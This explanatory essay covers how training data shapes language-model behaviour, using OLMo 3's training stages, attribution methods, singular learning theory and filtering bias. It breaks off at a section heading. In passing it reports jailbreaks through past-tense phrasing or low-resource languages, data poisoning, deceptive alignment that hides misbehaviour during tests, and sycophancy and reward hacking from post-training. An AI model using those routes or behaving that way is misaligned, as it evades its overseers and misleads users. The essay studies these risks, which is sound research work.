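# How Training Data Affects the Security, Safety and Resilience of Large Language Models, and Why Explaining a Model Requires Examining Its Data

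## How a language model learns from text, and what it means to explain one

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and estimates what comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and the software agents that browse and act on a user's behalf all run on such models. The model learns to make these estimates from text, without anyone writing down the rules. Engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. They run an enormous body of text, called the corpus, through the network and use an automatic procedure to adjust the weights until the estimates improve. This process produces the model's knowledge, its habitual responses and many of its weaknesses. Researchers disagree about how far the text determines the outcome, and about whether someone who has the finished weights but not the text can explain why the model behaves as it does.

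A language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens. Midtraining is a shorter round of the same task on selected, higher-quality text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually in three parts: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. "Training data" covers the material used in all these stages, including the scoring rules.

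### One training run

OLMo 3, a pair of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) described every stage of training in *Olmo 3* and released the data for each. Few developers disclose that much. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 model releases, gives OLMo 3 a score of 17 out of 24 for what its developers disclose about pretraining, compared with 8 for Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download.

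OLMo 3's sequence of training stages is ordinary, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same stages in the same order. OLMo 3 is no longer the newest model of its kind, since Ai2 (2026) announced a successor design, Olmo Hybrid, in March. It was also never the biggest. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes an open run, still under way in October 2026, with 535 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens.

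| Stage of OLMo 3 | Amount | Where the text comes from | What selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | Mostly public web pages | Filters, a quality classifier, benchmark scores of tiny test models |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | More than half from sources the developers label synthetic | Short trial runs on each candidate dataset |
| Long-document training | 50 or 100 billion tokens | One third long academic PDFs, the rest midtraining text | A filter on how well the text compresses |
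| Fine-tuning | about 2.25 million examples | Prompts from public collections, answers mostly from other models | Correctness checks, topic and licence filters |
| Preference training | 200,000 prompts | Two answers to each, from a large and a small model | The size of the model behind each answer |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | The answers come from OLMo 3 itself | Automatic checkers and a judge model |

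### Gathering and cleaning the web

The raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ai2's team took 104 of its snapshots, up to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. The team first used simple rules to remove pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages that a language classifier did not identify as English. This removed 84.6% of the documents.

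Removing exact copies cut the remaining pool by 67%, from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. A second pass removed near-copies, such as one article under two different site headers. A third removed passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across pages, such as menus and legal notices. These steps left 9.7 billion documents, about one in 26 of those originally collected, without any check on whether their contents were true.

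Next, Ettinger and colleagues gave every surviving page a topic label and a quality score. The quality classifier was trained on good examples, largely chatbot conversations and answers from a forum for simple explanations, and on ordinary web text as bad examples. A high score therefore means something close to "reads like a helpful answer". To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many tiny models, each with 30 million weights, on different mixtures, scored them on benchmark questions, and fitted a formula that predicts the scores from the mixture. The chosen mixture leans heavily towards science, mathematics and software, a balance effectively set by the choice of benchmarks.

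Web pages make up 76.1% of the pretraining tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and program code 6.9%. Most of the rest comes from mathematical web pages and papers, and Wikipedia accounts for 0.04%. Sources vary between corpora. *Dolma* (2024), an earlier Ai2 corpus of three trillion tokens, also drew on social media and public-domain books.

### What one prediction error does to the weights

Pretraining is a single exercise, repeated. The model takes in a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It then incurs a penalty, the loss, which is large if the token that really came next had a low probability. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the loss over a text of $N$ tokens as

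$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

where $x^i$ is the token at position $i$, $x^{<i}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights.

The sentence "Mixing bleach and vinegar is dangerous" is true because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Suppose that, after the first five words, a half-trained model gives "effective" a probability of 0.60 and "dangerous" only 0.10. The loss on the correct token, "dangerous", is $-\ln 0.10$, about 2.3. If the model had given it 0.90, the loss would have been about 0.1. The training procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a tiny step that way. At the network's output, the correct token's score gets an upward push proportional to one minus its probability, here 0.90. Every other token's score gets a downward push proportional to its own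 probability, so 0.60 for "effective". These pushes shrink toward zero as the probability of the correct token approaches one.

Now suppose the web is divided on the subject. Of 100 pages with this phrase, 70 continue with "dangerous" and 30, all of them cleaning tips, with "effective". Call the model's probability for "dangerous" $p$. The 70 pages push its score up by $70(1-p)$ in total and the other 30 push it down by $30p$. The pushes cancel when

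$$70(1-p) = 30p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p = 0.7.$$

Without other intervention, the model's predicted probabilities settle at the proportions in its corpus, whether or not the text is true. This is the basic reason frequent patterns affect the model more than rare ones. Real training is more complicated because millions of sentences share the same weights, so correcting the prediction for this phrase also shifts predictions about bleach and ammonia. A large model can also learn that chemistry pages and cleaning blogs continue the phrase differently, in which case 0.7 is only an average over the two.

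By the same arithmetic, removing duplicates changes how strongly a text influences the model. If 500 sites copy one blogger's cleaning tip, the tip gets 500 pushes before deduplication and roughly one after. Ai2's team then deliberately added back some repetition, using up to seven copies of the pages that the quality classifier scored highest. How often a claim appears in the training data therefore depends on both the web and the developers' choices.

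### From text predictor to assistant

Midtraining accounts for less than 2% of the tokens in OLMo 3's base training but has a disproportionately large effect. During this stage, the 7-billion-weight model's average on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8, and its coding average rose from 19.8 to 31.9. Part of the reason must be that the new text closely resembles the tests. For one dataset, the team took the 7,500 practice problems that come with a well-known mathematics benchmark and generated 100 similar problems from each. To choose among candidate datasets, the team ran short trials that compared training on 5 billion tokens of the new dataset plus 5 billion of web text with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, it ran 80 trials over 25 sources.

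Fine-tuning also uses next-token prediction, but on pairs of a prompt and a good answer. The prompts came from public collections, including logs of real conversations with chatbots. Most of the answers, with their step-by-step reasoning, came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Because copied answers can also carry over other traits of the models that wrote them, the team removed examples that mention other developers or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. About 86,000 of the 2.25 million examples (under 4%) are in the safety category, which includes attempts to trick a model into misbehaving.

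In preference training, each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the procedure raises the probability of the first relative to the second. For OLMo 3's reasoning model, the chosen answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller, and nobody compared the two to decide which was better. Further fine-tuning on the large model's answers alone made OLMo 3 worse, but the same answers helped when each was paired with one from the small model.

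Reinforcement learning gives the model prompts but no answers. The model generates a group of attempts at each prompt, and a checker assigns each attempt a reward. For mathematics, the checker compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. For open-ended chat, another language model grades the attempt between 0 and 1. The procedure then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, making the attempt more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, those two get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the team dropped such groups.

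The labels on the data don't always predict its effect. When the team ran this stage for 2,300 steps instead of 750, the 32-billion-weight model's score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the prompts were labelled only as mathematics, code, instruction following or chat. Some of the chat prompts come from an older fine-tuning set that contains safety material, which may partly explain the increase.

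In *Olmo 3*, Ai2 announced the model with a promise of "full traceability back to training data". That is a fair description for text from the web. But the essay *Open and Shut* points out that some of the later training text comes from models such as Qwen, whose own corpus is closed. One can trace a habit of OLMo 3's to a Qwen answer, but not to the data Qwen learned it from.

### Security, safety and resilience

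People use these three words loosely, and the failures they cover have different causes in the data.

Security means withstanding deliberate attack and not leaking data. A model whose corpus included a stranger's bank statement may recite the account number to anyone who hits on the right prompt. Ai2's team built a filter against this for its academic PDFs, using two smaller language models to detect personal details and to judge whether each type of document was meant for the public, and it removed 4.9% of them. (Attackers can also plant documents in a corpus on purpose, which is called poisoning.)

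Safety means not causing harm in use, with or without an attacker. The model that learned from cleaning blogs and tells someone to pour vinegar on bleach is unsafe, even though everyone involved meant well.

Resilience means staying secure, safe and accurate under unusual inputs, further training or tampering. OLMo 3's web filter keeps only English pages, so a question in Yoruba is unlike nearly all the text the model learned from, and the model may answer a harmful request in Yoruba that it would refuse in English. Fine-tuning includes about 97,000 multilingual examples, but this is a small amount compared with 5.93 trillion training tokens.

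### Three ways to explain an answer

Suppose someone asks a model "Can I clean a drain with bleach and vinegar?" and it answers "Yes". An explanation could point to the question, the model's internal components, or the text it learned from. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities developed around these three kinds of explanation while using much the same techniques. Each approach scores individual items, which may be input words, internal components or training documents. The most direct way to score an item is to remove it and see how the output changes.

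Explaining by input is the cheapest. The investigator deletes or replaces a word and reruns the model. (The literature calls this "feature attribution", which is unfortunate, since people who study the inside of models use "feature" for something else entirely.)

Explaining by internal parts takes more machinery. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activity. A feature, in the internal sense, is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept, so that the activity moves further along it when the text concerns, say, toxic gas. Features rarely line up with single neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things. To find them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that splits the activity into many features with few active at once. In a common version it takes an activity vector $a$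 and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b), \qquad \hat{a} = Vf + c,$$

where $f$ is a much longer list than $a$, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $W$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ are the small network's own weights. Training minimises $\lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |f_j|$. The first term makes the list good enough to rebuild the original activity. The second, with a strength $\lambda$ that the researcher sets, keeps most entries at zero, in the hope that each one left standing means one thing. Someone then looks at the passages that activate an entry most and gives it a name. A circuit is a subnetwork, a group of connected parts that together do a particular job, such as turning "bleach" plus "vinegar" into a warning.

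The name given to a feature is a guess until someone tests it by intervening on the feature. Madsen and colleagues, who work for Guide Labs, a company with a rival approach, warn that a feature can help reconstruct a model's activity even if the model's computation doesn't depend on it. Their point holds regardless of where they work. Researchers therefore switch features off and measure what happens.

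Explaining a model's answer by its training data means identifying which documents led the model to give that answer. The reference method, leave-one-out, is to delete a document, retrain the model from scratch and compare the two models' answers. OLMo 3's pretraining mix contains 3.87 billion documents, and base training of the larger model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 GPUs, so retraining for every document is impractical. Researchers instead estimate the effect of removing a document, for example with influence functions.

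For the drain question, with invented numbers, the three might come out like this. The model starts with a probability of 0.80 for "Yes".

| Explanation by | Test | Probability of "Yes" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Delete "vinegar" from the question | 0.78 |
| Input | Replace "clean a drain with" by "mix" | 0.30 |
| Internal parts | Switch off a "household tips" feature | 0.25 |
| Training documents | Retrain without the 30 cleaning-tip pages | 0.10 |

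These results are compatible, and they are useful to different people. The first two rows show a user that the answer depended mostly on the words about cleaning and very little on the dangerous ingredient. The third identifies something an engineer can suppress in this particular model. Only the last shows where the association came from, and therefore what to expect from the next model trained on the same corpus.

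The test in the last row can miss the combined effect of several pages. Deleting one of the 30 pages might lower the probability only from 0.80 to 0.79, so each page scored alone seems to matter little, even though together they produced the answer. Zhang and colleagues list the failure to detect such interactions as a known weakness of leave-one-out. Methods that score groups of documents avoid this problem, but the number of possible groups doubles with every document added.

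At least one model, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, has all three kinds of explanation built in. It can trace any piece of its output to input tokens, named concepts and training data. Madsen and colleagues report that, in the company's own comparison, it scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. To build it, Guide Labs had to label more than a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 concepts and train the model to use them, which only someone who has the corpus can do.

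## Four views of what determines a model's behaviour and what an explanation needs

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B on the assumption that a full explanation of a model must include its training text. Many researchers doubt this. Some think post-training affects the behaviour users see far more than the corpus does, which would make the corpus a poor place to look for causes. Others accept that the corpus matters but still want to explain only the weights, because the weights are what runs.

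Four positions have serious support. Two are about whether a deployed model's behaviour is determined mainly by the pretraining text (the corpus-first view) or by the training and testing that come afterwards (the later-training view). The other two are about whether explaining a model requires studying only the finished network (the weights-first view) or its data too (the joint view). One person can therefore hold a position from each pair. For example, someone might believe that the corpus determines nearly everything and still study only the weights, because the company that owns the corpus won't share it.

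### The corpus comes first

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave this view its best-known form. They were arguing against the easy assumption that a large enough scrape of the web must include everybody's point of view. In their account, the range of voices narrows at each step between people and corpus. Some people aren't online, and some leave platforms where other users harass them. The corpus for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filters narrow the range again. The makers of one well-known web corpus discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them to do with sex, and Bender and colleagues expected this to thin out sites built by and for LGBTQ people. (They gave no count.)

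Bender and colleagues recommended that developers start by "deciding what to put in", instead of scraping everything and removing unwanted material afterwards, and that they collect no more data than they can document. A team that skips the documentation incurs what the researchers call documentation debt, and ends up with a corpus too large to describe after the fact.

Auditing a model's answers without examining its corpus has two limitations. First, the tools for such audits are often models with biases of their own: a toxicity scorer may rate a sentence as more toxic merely because it mentions a marginalised group. Second, auditors have to know beforehand which groups to ask about, so an audit built around American categories of race and gender won't detect a prejudice about caste.

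Developers didn't follow the advice about size, as OLMo 3's corpus shows. Ai2 documented the corpus's sources and filters, so large corpora can be documented to some extent, but knowing how documents were filtered is far from knowing what billions of them contain.

More recent supporters worry less about whose voices get into the corpus and more about what a model learns to do from it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) note that attacks succeed on models that have had safety training. They take this as evidence that such training teaches a model to refuse without removing what it knows, or in their words, "alignment is *not* unlearning". Research on unlearning (making a trained model forget something) suggests that removing knowledge afterwards is very hard, so they changed the text before pretraining. Deleting every harmful page would leave the model ignorant of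 history, so they had a language model rewrite many pages instead. The caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. The worst pages became dialogues in which one party makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. The researchers report that successful attacks on their small model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

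Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, extend the argument from knowledge to dispositions. They define an alignment prior as the spread of good and bad behaviours that a pretrained model draws on when someone tells it to play a particular character. If much of the web's writing about AI depicts machines that lie and grab power, a model told "You are an AI assistant" may predict that an AI assistant does those things, and then do them. They pretrained models on varying amounts of such writing and found that the resulting differences in behaviour shrank but persisted after identical post-training. They present their method as a complement to post-training, which is a milder claim than that the corpus determines behaviour.

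If the corpus-first view is right, two models with different corpora should stay different after the same post-training, and attacks should be able to recover knowledge that post-training suppresses. Knowledge that was never in the corpus should stay absent from the model, though this expectation is the least certain of the three. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also argues for working on safety during pretraining, but it warns that a model can combine and extend entirely safe texts into unsafe behaviour. For example, a corpus with no recipe for poison gas will still contain school chemistry that a model could build on.

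The supporters agree that the corpus matters, but they don't all want the same corpus, and their agreement doesn't settle who should choose it. Bender and colleagues distrusted crude filters and wanted people to choose texts with the affected communities in mind. Maini and colleagues trained their filter on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled, so the filter's working definition of harm came from another company's model.

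### Later training and testing decide

Tice and colleagues say that the field's focus on post-training assumes pretraining produces "a relatively neutral substrate", a capable text predictor whose values later training shapes. They think this assumption is wrong, but there is a good case for it.

A model pretrained on the web can continue a text in the manner of a chemist, a cleaning blogger or a con man. Post-training selects among these, so it has the most influence on what a user sees. For instance, OLMo 3's jump in safety scores came from more reinforcement learning, with no change to its pretraining text. Some faults also begin in post-training, and cleaner web pages wouldn't have prevented them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, say that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking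 (earning a high score without doing the task) arise primarily during post-training and because of it.

The view is also practical, because harm comes from what a model does, which developers can measure. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two arguments of this kind before answering them. The first, which they call engineering sufficiency, is that experiments, benchmarks and fixes after the fact are enough as long as systems keep improving. The second, safety pragmatism, is that companies are deploying these systems now, so reducing harm can't wait for a deeper theory.

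Biderman and colleagues grant that current engineering works and that stopgaps are often necessary, but they object that the fixes don't generalise. They point to research in which safety-trained models answered forbidden questions after further training on harmless data, or when users phrased the questions in the past tense or in a language with little training text. They also cite DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men when asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests.

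The DALL-E 2 fix changed the request and left the weights alone, so it shows little about what post-training can do. The past-tense result is stronger evidence against the later-training view. If post-training had changed what the model treats as harmful, the model should refuse "How did people make this?" at least as often as "How do I make this?" Instead, it seems to have learned to refuse certain phrasings.

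On the later-training view, models trained on different corpora should behave alike after enough of the same post-training. A fault that developers find and train away should not return, and models that do well in tests should also do well in deployment. That last prediction depends entirely on how closely real use resembles the tests.

### Explain the weights

Most supporters of the weights-first view work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a network's algorithms from its weights and internal activity. The motive, as Barez and colleagues put it, is that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

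The most obvious argument for the weights-first view is that the weights are what is deployed. A customer who downloads a model can inspect its weights. If somebody tampered with them after training, the change is in the weights and not in any corpus. The corpus is also usually secret or too large to examine. Bender and colleagues warn about data too large to document after the fact and advise starting again with less. For anyone who can't follow that advice, the warning is a reason to examine the weights instead.

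Chance also affects a model's behaviour, because training begins from random weights and takes examples in a random order. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which runs that differed only in these random choices produced models with different internal mechanisms and different behaviour on unusual inputs. If one corpus can yield several models, reading the corpus cannot show which one a company has deployed.

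Testing may also miss a model that behaves well whenever it is being tested and pursues something else afterwards, which is known as deceptive alignment. Supporters of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability think that only a full account of the model's internal algorithms could rule this out. Barez and colleagues take their description from Gao, who set out the programme and its measures of success in 2025. One measure is whether someone can use a feature's written description to predict when the feature will be active. Another is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears when researchers disable the circuit and remains when they disable everything else. An account that met these standards ought to predict what a model will do with inputs that nobody has tried, without using any training documents. Gao concedes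 that current tools fall far short.

The argument from chance also counts against the weights-first view, because a correct explanation of one set of weights may be useless for explaining the next model. For example, if a neuron in layer 8 tracks who is doing what to whom in a sentence, but does something else in the next training run, its original role was an accident of the first run. Biderman and colleagues report that broad mechanisms often recur across model sizes and stages of training, although the neurons involved fluctuate considerably, and that in some settings even the broad mechanisms vary.

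### Explain the data and the weights together

In 2015 Chris Olah, who went on to start the research programme on circuits, wrote that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". Ten years later Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, put the remark at the head of their own argument. (Strictly, "the data it works on" could mean the inputs a model receives as well as the text it learned from. They use it for the training data.)

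They accept much of the later-training view, calling fine-tuning and preference training "surprisingly effective" at turning text predictors into assistants. They add that nearly all such methods work by changing the data the model trains on. In their account, the developer controls the data, which shapes structures inside the network, and those structures determine what the network does in new situations. Developers change the data and test the resulting behaviour, but they understand little about the structures that connect the two.

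The problem with this approach is underspecification, meaning that the training data don't single out one solution. In the bleach example, suppose every training text about bleach and vinegar contains a warning, while texts about bleach and water contain none. One network learns that acids release chlorine from bleach. Another learns that the words "bleach" and "vinegar" together call for a warning. Both fit the data perfectly and have the same loss. But when a user asks about bleach and lemon juice, which no training text mentions, only the first network warns her.

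Test questions drawn from the same kind of text would not have distinguished the two networks. Looking inside the network might show which rule it uses. The simplest reason to examine the data as well is that they show why both rules were available and what to add (a few pages about lemon juice) so that only the right one fits.

### When a worse fit wins

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues go further. They argue that training may settle on a simpler solution that fits the data slightly worse, even if the data do single out the right one. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

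The theory concerns Bayesian inference. Instead of picking one setting $w$ of the weights, Bayesian inference gives every setting a share of belief. The share is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-n\ell_n(w)}$, where $\varphi(w)$ is how plausible the setting was before any data, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\ell_n(w)$ is the average loss on them. Now take a region $U$ of neighbouring settings that all amount to roughly the same solution. Its total share is proportional to

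$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

A region can therefore do well by containing settings that fit closely or by containing a great many settings that fit fairly well. For large $n$, and under some technical conditions,

$$-\log Z_n(U) \approx n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda \log n.$$

Here $u$ is the best setting in the region, $\ell_n(u)$ is its loss, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which measures the solution's complexity. The logarithms are natural. The region with the smaller total has the larger share of belief.

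The $\lambda \log n$ term comes from counting settings. With $n$ examples, the data can barely distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about $1/n$, so what counts is how much of the region lies within $1/n$ of its best loss. That volume shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of $n^{-\lambda}$ is $\lambda\log n$. A simple solution sits in a broad basin where many small changes to the weights do no harm, and its $\lambda$ is small. A complicated solution needs its weights just so, and its $\lambda$ is large. (In an ordinary statistical model $\lambda$ is half the number of adjustable parameters.)

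Now let two solutions compete, with invented numbers. The simple one has $\lambda = 10$ and the complex one $\lambda = 50$, but the simple one's loss is 0.01 higher, which means that it typically gives the correct answer about 1% less probability. The simple solution pays $0.01n$ for its worse fit and saves $(50-10)\log n$ by being simpler. It stays ahead as long as

$$0.01\,n < 40\log n, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{n}{\log n} < 4{,}000.$$

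| Training examples $n$ | Cost of the worse fit, $0.01n$ | Saving from simplicity, $40\log n$ | Lead of the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | 266 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | 268 |
| 42,600 | 426 | 426 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | −539 |

The lead in the last column is the logarithm of the odds, so a lead of 266 means the result is virtually certain. Bayesian inference assigns a higher probability to the worse-fitting solution up to about 43,000 examples, and to the better-fitting one beyond that.

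Forty-three thousand examples sounds like nothing beside trillions of tokens. But the crossover depends on the gap in average loss, and a fault that shows only in rare situations hardly affects the average. If the gap is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the same values of $\lambda$, the simple solution stays ahead until about 6.3 million examples. OLMo 3's fine-tuning set has about 2.25 million. (Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.)

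Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this could happen with human values, which have many exceptions and edge cases. A crude rule that fits most of the training examples may need far less of the network. They add that compression, which developers use to fit models onto phones, makes them simpler but less accurate and could make the problem worse.

### How far the argument reaches

The more serious of the result's two acknowledged limits is that developers train language models by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Gradient descent follows one path through the weights and may not end where Bayesian belief is greatest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that the two methods behave alike, with later training steps corresponding to larger $n$. In support, they cite an experiment on small networks trained to do linear regression from examples in their input. As the theory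 would suggest, training first moved towards the solution with the lower estimated $\lambda$ and then towards the one with the higher.

That is encouraging for the theory, but the simple solution here was a general method, while the complex one had memorised the training tasks. The bias towards simplicity therefore favoured the solution that carries over to new problems. The bias can help or harm, depending on whether the intended behaviour happens to be the simple one.

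The other limit is that the approximation omits smaller terms, which grow no faster than $\log\log n$, and the comparison assumes that they cancel between the two regions. In the worked example, a leftover difference of 10 would move the crossover by only about 1,100 examples. If $n$ is small, or the two solutions are nearly equal in complexity, a leftover difference could change which solution the comparison favours.

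The authors call the result a proof of concept, which seems right, since they give no values of $\lambda$ for aligned and misaligned versions of any language model. The argument shows that correct data don't guarantee the intended solution, at least for an idealised learner, but not how often real training goes wrong in this way. The case for the joint view rests mainly on underspecification, which doesn't depend on this mathematics.

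*You Are What You Eat* replies to two objections. The first is that alignment doesn't need a theory connecting internal structure to behaviour, because machine learning reached its present state by trial and error with essentially no such theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond with the history of steam engines. Engineers built them by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, people died in accidents, governments investigated, and safety came to require thermodynamics. The history is apt, but it also supports the objection, since the theory came after the engines and the accidents. The two sides disagree about whether AI developers can safely learn in that order.

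The second objection is that the understanding they want is unattainable, and that effort should go into policy and guardrails around deployed models. They reply that sparse autoencoders have already found much interpretable structure in large models, and that bigger networks may be easier to understand if they converge on simpler shared structure. This reply is weaker than the first, because finding some structure doesn't show that anyone can find enough. Biderman and colleagues also note that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can find different features in the same model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit it is "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding needed for safety is out of reach.

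### Joining the kinds of explanation

If an explanation needs both data and weights, researchers must connect the scores they give to documents with the scores they give to internal parts. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is easier than it looks, because the same three methods can score words, internal parts and documents. Researchers can remove an item and see what changes. They can compute a gradient, the rate at which the output or the loss responds to a small change in the item. Or they can run many trials with random subsets of items and fit a simple additive formula to the results.

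The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, shows that a method can transfer directly from one view to another. Suppose that either of two cleaning blogs would be enough to make a model approve of mixing bleach and vinegar. Leave-one-out, which deletes one blog at a time, gives each a score of zero because the other is still there. The Shapley value averages what each blog contributes when they are added one at a time, in every possible order. Whichever blog comes first produces the whole effect, and each comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit. Researchers have used the same rule to score words in a prompt and neurons in a network. Like any method that scores groups, it can require a lot of computation because there are so many subsets to evaluate.

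Zhang and colleagues argue for combining the scores because each can miss patterns that another reveals. Input scores may not show that a model relies on a person's race or sex, while examining its neurons reveals a group that encodes such a pattern. Scores for training documents can then identify the examples that produced it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one kind of attribution alone "is insufficient to understand model behavior". Some researchers object that the three fields have done well separately and should remain so. Zhang and colleagues grant that a method is easier to compare with others from its own field, but reply that unification is possible and can inspire new research.

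However, scoring a document and a neuron with the same formula does not necessarily show how the document gave rise to the neuron. Zhang and colleagues list that link among the questions for future research.

One way to study that link is to observe a network during training. Biderman and colleagues give an example from image recognition, where researchers had found neurons that respond to a single class of object and seemed ideal for explaining the network. Experiments later showed that these neurons made the network perform worse, and a study of the training process then identified them as leftovers from its early stages. Someone with only the finished weights could easily have thought they were central to how the network works.

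Biderman and colleagues want a science that can predict a property of a model before training ends, then correct a run that is going wrong, and finally design training that reliably produces the property. So far developers can do the first of these well for the loss, which they forecast from the size of the model and the amount of computation. They have nothing as dependable for bias or safety. (Biderman, Barez and Saphra are authors of both this paper and the Barez survey, so the two shouldn't count as independent support.)

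Madsen and colleagues argue, more radically, that because ordinary training optimises only prediction, nothing ensures that the finished model has parts that correspond to a usable explanation. They also raise the Rashomon problem, a form of underspecification. Many different models can fit the same data equally well, so even a faithful explanation of one of them may be arbitrary. They propose building the explanation into the model during training, as they did with Steerling-8B.

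### Where the views part

The four views lead to different expectations on nine questions.

1. Does skewed text produce answers with the same skew? The corpus-first view implies a close link, which post-training should be able to break if the later-training view is right.
2. Do dispositions from the corpus survive identical post-training? No other question divides those two views so directly.
3. How few planted documents can change a model? If a tiny number is enough, the overall make-up of a corpus is a poor guide to its dangers, and ordinary testing may miss a behaviour that needs a trigger.
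4. Does the number of times a text appears predict what a model recites and which facts it gets wrong?
5. Does a model stay safe when developers remove dangerous text before training? Maini and colleagues give reasons to expect a lasting benefit, and *Beyond Safe Data* gives reasons to expect gaps.
6. Can people tell by reading documents what a model will learn from them? Underspecification suggests that they often can't.
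7. Can researchers explain the weights without the data? The weights-first view stands or falls here.
8. Can they trace a behaviour back to the documents behind it, in a corpus of realistic size? The joint view needs this to work in practice as well as in principle.
9. Who can examine the training data? If only the developer can, outsiders may have to work from weights and tests, however good the case for using the data.

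## Bias: how skewed text becomes skewed answers

Evidence that skewed text produces skewed associations predates today's language models. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues tested word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large amount of web text. Names of flowers were closer to pleasant words than names of insects were, and names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were. Psychologists had already found both associations in people.

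Cleaning the text can add a skew of its own. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, the corpus with the 400-word blocklist that Bender and colleagues had criticised, and found that terms for groups who face discrimination became rarer after filtering, as Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) recount in *What Are They Filtering Out?*

### Who the text mentions and whom the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a broader version of that test on five samples of the web from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They matched the people named in the documents to a database that records gender and origin. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of these people, and 79% of the mentions were of men. They then applied seven filters of the kinds that developers have used and counted what each one removed. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from former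 colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

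The paper's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for most of the filters aimed at harmful content, but the two quality filters remove far more text and affect men more. If the percentages apply to mentions, C4's word list lowers women's share from 21.5% to about 21.2%, while the Reddit filter raises it to about 24.7%. Both changes are small compared with the imbalance before filtering. Counts also don't measure how the text describes people. A word list that deletes pornography may remove many mentions of women and still improve the average description of them.

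Filtering can disadvantage dialects more than demographic groups, because a filter may score unfamiliar grammar as poor quality. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major corpora, and that filters remove a disproportionate amount of it.

### Which languages and outlets supply the text

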